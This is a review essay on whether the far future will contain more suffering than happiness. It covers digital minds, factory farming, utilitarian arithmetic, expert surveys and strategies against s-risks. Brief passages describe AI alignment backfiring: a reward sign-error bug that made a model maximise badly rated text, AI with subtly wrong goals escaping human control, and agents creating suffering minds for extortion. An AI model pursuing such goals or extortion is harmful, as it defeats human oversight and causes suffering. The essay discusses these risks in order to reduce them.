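Factory farming is the most troubling example of harm as a by-product. People developed it to get cheap meat, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals now live in it, probably with more suffering than happiness. The two writers think humanity is likely to abolish or reform it as moral concern widens and meat substitutes get cheaper. DiGiovanni replies that someone in 1921 could have trusted moral progress to prevent a large increase in the suffering humans cause, and would have been badly wrong. Digital minds will seem even stranger to us than chickens do, so we may be slower to care about them.

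A reader responding to Brauner and Grosse-Holz cited chickens to question their assumption that the side effects on sentient tools will average out to zero. Farmers' indifference has led to severe confinement, disease and breeds in chronic pain, and the reader suspected that wild jungle fowl have better lives. One of the two authors replied that minds could still be better off existing even if people used them in harsher conditions than their designers had planned for. But he or she agreed that this part of the article was speculative, had never given it much weight, and thought the later arguments were more robust, such as the danger of aliens colonizing space instead of humans.

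Their projection of the present into the future is just as fragile. They modelled a future in which humans much like us spread through space with their animals. That future had positive value when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative value when they used the square root of that number, because small animals then counted for much more. A creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows whether either rule is right.

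DiGiovanni's moral objection would remain even if all these forecasts were favorable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up happy lives and subtract unhappy ones. By their method, a world containing any number of people in constant agony would be better than a world of very happy people with no suffering, as long as the first world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering ten times the weight of happiness doesn't avoid it, since ten times as many barely good lives would make up the difference. DiGiovanni argues that people who can't accept this conclusion should doubt whether even a huge surplus of happiness would make the future good.

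Jacy Anthis's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) criticises both *What We Owe the Future* and the article by Brauner and Grosse-Holz for leaving out too many arguments. One is that the case for optimism is strongest if the beings who can suffer can also protect themselves, but future societies may contain huge numbers of small, strange minds with nothing to bargain with. Another is that an agent could create suffering minds to extort resources from a rival who cares about them. Anthis also notes that factory farming supports both sides. It suggests that humans rarely aim to hurt animals, but also that they can know about terrible harm, have the power to stop it, and choose not to.

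Anthis scored the arguments for and against and combined the scores in several ways, using other people's estimates as well. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often the calculations gave each result, not the probabilities of good and bad futures. Anthis gives equal weight to a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering, so the negative results don't come from weighting suffering much more heavily, as Tomasik does. But the scores are subjective, and because the arguments overlap, the same evidence can easily be counted twice.

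### Surviving now and deciding later

Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they find that colonizing space would be a disaster, they can decide against it. Extinction would take that choice away. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the argument that our descendants could decide against colonizing space, but think it adds little. To do that, our descendants would need better judgement than ours, the will to act on it despite strong economic incentives, and enough coordination to stop any single group from going anyway. People able to do all that would probably have colonized space fairly humanely. The worst futures would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't refrain from colonizing space.

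If half of all futures are worth +1 and half are worth −1, the average is zero. If people could recognise and stop every bad future, the average would rise to 0.5, but if they could stop only one in ten, it would rise to just 0.05. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated a similarly small value of 0.07 for the option to stop bad futures, using their own model with a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future.

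Anthis goes further and calls the argument circular. Pessimists doubt that humanity will use its power well, so an optimist can't answer them by assuming that it will use this power well. Survival can also close off choices. For example, nobody may be able to call back self-replicating probes once they are on their way to other stars.

The charge of circularity is strongest against people who think humans are the problem. As Anthis acknowledges, someone whose main fears are aliens or evolutionary pressure could consistently trust humans to choose well. The same is true of someone who thinks extinction could come within a few years, since the people choosing would be much like people today.

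### What experts expect of digital minds

Many of these arguments depend on whether computers will ever feel anything. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, which leaves Pearce in a small minority. The experts put the chance that someone will eventually create them at 73%. Their median estimates were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

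They also expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Given that, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Capacity for welfare is how much they could enjoy or suffer, so the forecast doesn't indicate which they would do.

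The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would fare well. Their mean forecast for the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first was slightly above neutral, at 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. The optimists thought that designers might build minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would work better, and that digital minds might be able to change whatever distressed them. The pessimists thought that training might hurt digital minds and that owners might treat them as tools.

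The experts were even more divided about what share of these minds humans would create on purpose. The median estimate was 37%, but many experts said almost none and many others said almost all. This matters for the argument from intent, because developers who don't realise they are creating a mind can't intend it to be happy.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and warn that they probably included too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. That could have raised the probabilities, though the median AI researcher in a larger and more representative survey also gave even odds by 2050. The effect on the welfare forecasts is harder to judge. These cover only the first decade and only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so they exclude most of the suffering subroutines that worry Tomasik.

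### Falling short of the best

MacAskill has since become more interested in how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that a near-best future, or "eutopia", is hard to reach. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. The sailors are more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if they are heading towards it, or if only some of their boats need to get there.

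They think the range of near-best futures is probably small. A civilization could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of its potential through one moral mistake, such as mistreating its digital minds. MacAskill describes the value of the future as a product of many factors. With six factors, a civilization that scored 70% on each would achieve only 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of the best possible value. On most plausible moral views, too, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

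In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, MacAskill raises an estimate from *What We Owe the Future*. He had thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be, and he now says 5% to 10%. But an expected value of 10% could mean that every future reaches 10% of the best, or that there is a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of one at −12.5%, where suffering outweighs happiness.

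The product model can't distinguish these cases, because if every factor runs from 0 to 1, the result never falls below zero. The model describes how a civilization could waste its opportunities, but a future in which suffering outweighs happiness requires something more, such as large numbers of minds in pain. DiGiovanni suggests how a failed attempt at utopia could lead to such a future. Great value may require many things at once, whereas intense pain is terrible by itself, so a civilization that gets one of those things wrong could lose most of the value without reducing the suffering.

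But a future that is close to the best possible one can contain more suffering than a future that is far from it. Suppose the best possible future has a million units of happiness. A universe with one happy planet and no other life might produce 10 units of happiness and no suffering, which is 0.001% of the best. A crowded galaxy might produce 950,000 units of happiness and 50,000 of suffering. A classical utilitarian would subtract the suffering from the happiness and rate the galaxy at 90% of the best. MacAskill would count the single happy planet as an enormous loss, while Tomasik would much prefer it to the galaxy.

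## What the argument implies for people who want to reduce suffering

Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering to work on making the future less bad, even though the claim that it will probably contain vast suffering might seem to be a reason to oppose efforts to keep humanity alive. In a long footnote to *Against Wishful Thinking*, he separates how bad the future will be, B, from the probability that there will be one, P. Expected badness is B × P.

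### Changing B and changing P

A small effort changes expected badness by about

B × ΔP + P × ΔB

where Δ means "the change in". A third term, ΔB × ΔP, is the product of two tiny numbers, and Tomasik ignores it. Suppose B is 100 and P is 0.8, and a project lowers B by 0.001 but raises P by 0.00001. The first term adds 0.001 to expected badness and the second removes 0.0008, so the project does slightly more harm than good. If the future is bad, a project helps only when it lowers B by a larger percentage than it raises P.

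Tomasik doubts that anyone could improve the future enough to make it good on balance, at which point raising P would also help. He supposes that 100 million people seriously affect the future's course. Someone who recruits 100 friends then has a millionth of the total influence, which would make a bad future good only if it was already almost exactly neutral. He allows that people with similar minds may make similar choices, which would give each of them a little more influence. He isn't sure that even humanity as a whole could make the future good, because evolutionary, economic and political forces are so hard to control.

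The figure of 100 million may be far too high for AI. If 10,000 people effectively decide how to build the first superintelligence, 100 recruits would be 1% of them. That would make Tomasik's "basically impossible" too strong, but his practical advice still holds, since lowering B does good even if the future stays bad. He thinks Pearce confuses improving the future with making a good future likely, when people can do the first without the second.

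Some projects change both numbers. In a 2013 forum post, Tomasik considered efforts to prevent nuclear war. He scored bad colonization at −1 and good colonization at +1, and gave them chances of 70% and 30%, for an expected value of −0.4. He put the chance that a nuclear winter would permanently halt technological progress at 0.004. For every such disaster he guessed there would be about 40 nuclear wars from which civilization recovered, a total probability of 0.16. He assumed that avoiding one of those wars would make the future 5% less barbaric, and that the chance of colonization was 0.2. The value of preventing nuclear war is then

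(−0.4 × 0.004) + (0.16 × 5% × 0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

Tomasik admitted that he rigged the numbers to balance. The result depends heavily on the 5%, since 2% would make the total −0.00096 and 10% would make it +0.0016. The first term also seems to contain a mistake, because it treats every prevented halt as leading to colonization, while the second term gives colonization only a 20% chance. Applying the 20% to both terms changes the first to −0.00032 and the total to +0.00128, which makes preventing nuclear war worthwhile.

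In the post, Tomasik concluded that much work against catastrophes might be acceptable to people who fear space colonization, because most catastrophes would make civilization more brutal without ending it. He also acknowledged that how humane society was beforehand would matter little if Darwinian competition overrides human values anyway. On 19 March 2013, he added a note saying that he found the argument less convincing and was more worried that people working against extinction were causing astronomical suffering.

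### Bargaining with people who want to settle space

Tomasik also wrote in that post that he would press a button to stop post-humans from colonizing the galaxy. But in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, he argues against fighting people who want to colonize space. He expects somebody to develop the technology whatever its critics do, and to end up with most of the world's power. He would let them spread into space if they did more to prevent suffering there.

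For illustration, a 1% chance of stopping colonization would remove 1% of the suffering expected from it, while a 20% chance of an agreement that cut the suffering by a quarter would remove 5%. An agreement also avoids the risk of mistakenly stopping technological development, which Tomasik thinks has a 30% chance of preventing more suffering than it causes. He also fears a backlash that would make "suffering reducers", his name for people whose main moral aim is to reduce suffering, a despised group, much as the Unabomber's attacks tarnished other critics of technology.

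His other argument comes from game theory. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If the efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted their money. Suppose each group gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both lobby, while a group that lobbies alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, each group does better by lobbying whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If the groups keep meeting, and a betrayal ends cooperation for good, a group that betrays the other gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. A group therefore gains nothing by betraying the other if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round.

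Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which the best strategies were never the first to betray. He concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should start by cooperating and should retaliate only temporarily, and only if the other side shows no concern for suffering.

Small bargains of this kind are practical. Two donors about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns could instead give the money to a project they both like, and each could check that the other had paid. The large bargain is much harder to enforce. Suffering reducers would hold back now, but the colonizers might not have to keep their side for centuries. By then, on Tomasik's forecast, the colonizers would hold the power and might never need the suffering reducers again. Today's supporters of colonization can't bind whoever controls the spacecraft later,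 and DiGiovanni notes that distance could severely reduce settlements' ability to coordinate. Suffering reducers also have little bargaining power, because they have only a tiny chance of stopping colonization.

Most people already dislike suffering, so if preventing it took only 1% of a spacefaring civilization's resources, many might agree to do so without getting anything in return. That would be persuasion more than trade, and it is a good reason to stay friendly even if nobody could enforce a treaty. Friendliness also has a drawback. Tomasik guessed in 2013 that of every four people he brought into effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible, three might join the optimists.

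### Showing people how much suffering there is

*Against Wishful Thinking* proposes exposing people to the reality of suffering, starting with factory farms and moving on to wild animals. Tomasik called the benefit of this exposure a hypothesis worth testing. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly in studies about farm animals and present-day human victims.

In the most relevant experiment, Espinosa, Borau and Treich (2024), in *Impact of NGOs’ undercover videos on citizens’ emotions and pro-social behaviors*, showed a random subset of 3,310 French adults secret footage from an intensive farm. Participants could then give real money to animal charities and petitions. Those who hadn't seen the video gave 16.4% of their money on average, and the video raised this by 3.8 percentage points. Some viewers spent five minutes on an unrelated travel survey before donating. This break reduced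 the video's effect on their emotions by about 84%, but reduced its effect on donations by only 29%.

Espinosa and colleagues also asked 50 activists from the organisation that made the video to predict the results. The median activist expected people to give 43.5% without the video and 28 percentage points more with it. Although these activists spend their time exposing suffering, they were far too hopeful about how others would respond. The video's effect may be smaller outside an experiment, where people can avoid such footage and the industry can reply.

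Changing what people eat is harder than getting a donation. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined 41 studies, with about 87,000 participants, that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Many of the 112 interventions, such as changing how food choices are arranged, had nothing to do with suffering. The review *Consumers’ Attitudes towards Animal Suffering* describes a German study in which 150 of 590 people thought they would eat less meat after reading about its effects on animals. It also warns that showing people how farms cause suffering can prompt them to justify eating meat.

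People sometimes avoid empathy even when nobody is suffering. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 296 Americans to choose between sharing the feelings of people in photographs and describing their appearance. Participants chose empathy 34% of the time when the photograph showed one person and 53% when it showed a group. They also said that empathizing with one person took more effort than describing one. The faces were mostly neutral, so the study can't show whether people would choose or avoid empathy when shown pictures of mass suffering.

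Tomasik also wondered whether suffering makes people more compassionate or more selfish. In *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2016) ran two studies, one online and one in a laboratory. They found that people who had been through worse adversity reported more empathy, which was associated with more compassion, charitable giving and help for a stranger. *Epidemiology of compassion*, a review, found a positive link between past hardship and compassion in nine of 13 tests.

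Later experiments by Lim and DeSteno are more directly relevant to astronomical numbers of victims. People usually feel more compassion for one victim than for many. In these experiments, people who had known little adversity tended to feel less compassion as the number of victims rose, while those who had known a lot felt more. According to The Psychologist, the four experiments recruited almost 700 people and left out the middle third, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would across the whole population.

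None of this shows that hardship causes compassion, since people who differ in past adversity differ in other ways too. There is also evidence of harm. PsyPost's *Childhood adversity associated with increased emotional response to others’ suffering in adulthood* describes a study that linked early adversity to more distress at other people's pain, but not clearly to helping them more. *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior* reports that some older Irish survivors of abuse within the family described compassion fatigue alongside greater empathy. Watching a video is also very different from living through starvation.

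So exposure probably increases concern a little, at least for a cause people can act on immediately. These studies didn't test whether it changes people's views of space colonization, and it could make them either more or less supportive. Tomasik worries that someone who learns about wild-animal suffering may decide that humans must survive to help the insects.

### Preventing the worst outcomes

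People who want to reduce suffering have increasingly focused on the worst things that could happen if civilization does spread. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, recommends a "fail-safe" approach of identifying the futures we least want and steering AI away from them. Gloor and David Althaus make a similar case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They compare creating great happiness without great suffering to hitting a bullseye, and argue that avoiding the worst areas of the dartboard could be easier.

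This strategy makes most sense if a few terrible futures contain most of the expected suffering. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally likely futures contain 10 units of suffering each and the other contains 10,000. The rare future accounts for 100 of the roughly 110 expected units, so preventing it would do about ten times as much good as removing all suffering from the other 99. If suffering were spread more evenly, it would make more sense to work on its familiar causes, as Pearce wants to.

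DiGiovanni sorts the possible work into targeted projects, which try to block a specific route to disaster, and broad ones, which might help in many futures. Aligning AI with human intentions, the obvious targeted project, could backfire by giving a cruel dictator a more obedient tool or by producing an AI that almost, but not quite, shares human values. DiGiovanni gives a real, low-stakes example of the kind of sign error Tomasik hoped was unrealistic. OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

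DiGiovanni thinks research on cooperation between AIs is a safer choice, since it might prevent the kind of extortion Anthis described. Researchers are looking for bargaining methods that rival AIs would have reason to accept, even when they disagree about what is fair. Another proposal would change an AI's preferences so that rivals have less to gain from destructive conflict.

The broad projects include making politics more stable and more open to compromise, and widening moral concern to animals and digital minds. Wider concern could also increase suffering, because people who value such beings might create far more of them, some with miserable lives. If an AI then got its makers' values slightly wrong, it could hurt more kinds of beings. This is a serious problem for Tomasik's hope that concern for wild animals will make people more careful about space.

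*The moral blind spot in AI governance* (2026), by Jon Leighton and David Veldran, brings these worries into AI policy. It covers human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows society's flawed values. Leighton and Veldran want policymakers and developers to make preventing suffering a priority, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. Human control is a good safeguard against AI with the wrong goals but a weaker one against flawed values, because the people in control may hold those values. The harms the paper lists range from unemployment to digital suffering, and a government could make progress on unemployment without doing anything about s-risks.

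The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* warns that AI could increase suffering by intensifying conflict, concentrating power or strengthening harmful institutions. It recommends checking whether existing policy proposals also reduce suffering, and adjusting those that don't. Another article on the Center's website reports that AI policies rarely mention animals, and usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem when they do. But the Center's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* does not make AI the only priority, because a small group may have little influence over such a crowded field. It favours building up the field and studying neglected topics, such as artificial suffering and cooperation between AIs.

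Funding is also available for research on digital minds, a related field. The newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope’s encyclical on AI* (2026) announced fellowships and project grants from the funder Longview, which especially wanted to support work on AI introspection, law and governance, and how AI agents interact and trade.

### What classical utilitarians can support

Althaus and Gloor argue that people with many different values should want to reduce s-risks. For a classical utilitarian, how much priority s-risks deserve depends on how much suffering the future will contain. They imagine adding 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This would be an s-risk, but if each unhappy life cancels one happy life, preventing it would save only a ten-billionth of the future's value. A classical utilitarian would do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by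 a ten-billionth of its current level.

The comparison changes if suffering is more common. If the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, halving the suffering raises its net value from 90 to 95. To do as much good by preventing extinction, someone would have to raise the chance of survival from, say, 80% to about 84.4%. Althaus and Gloor think expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, but they reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists have given them. A classical utilitarian who agrees has good reason to fund at least the cheapest work on s-risks, especially since so few people do it.

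Classical utilitarians and people focused on reducing suffering can both support keeping sadists away from powerful AI. Both can also support preventing wars between AIs, because such wars would destroy happiness as well as cause suffering. They disagree more about human survival, and about limits on creating digital minds that would prevent happy minds as well as suffering ones. Most classical utilitarians want as much AI alignment as possible, while DiGiovanni doubts that more alignment would reliably reduce s-risks.
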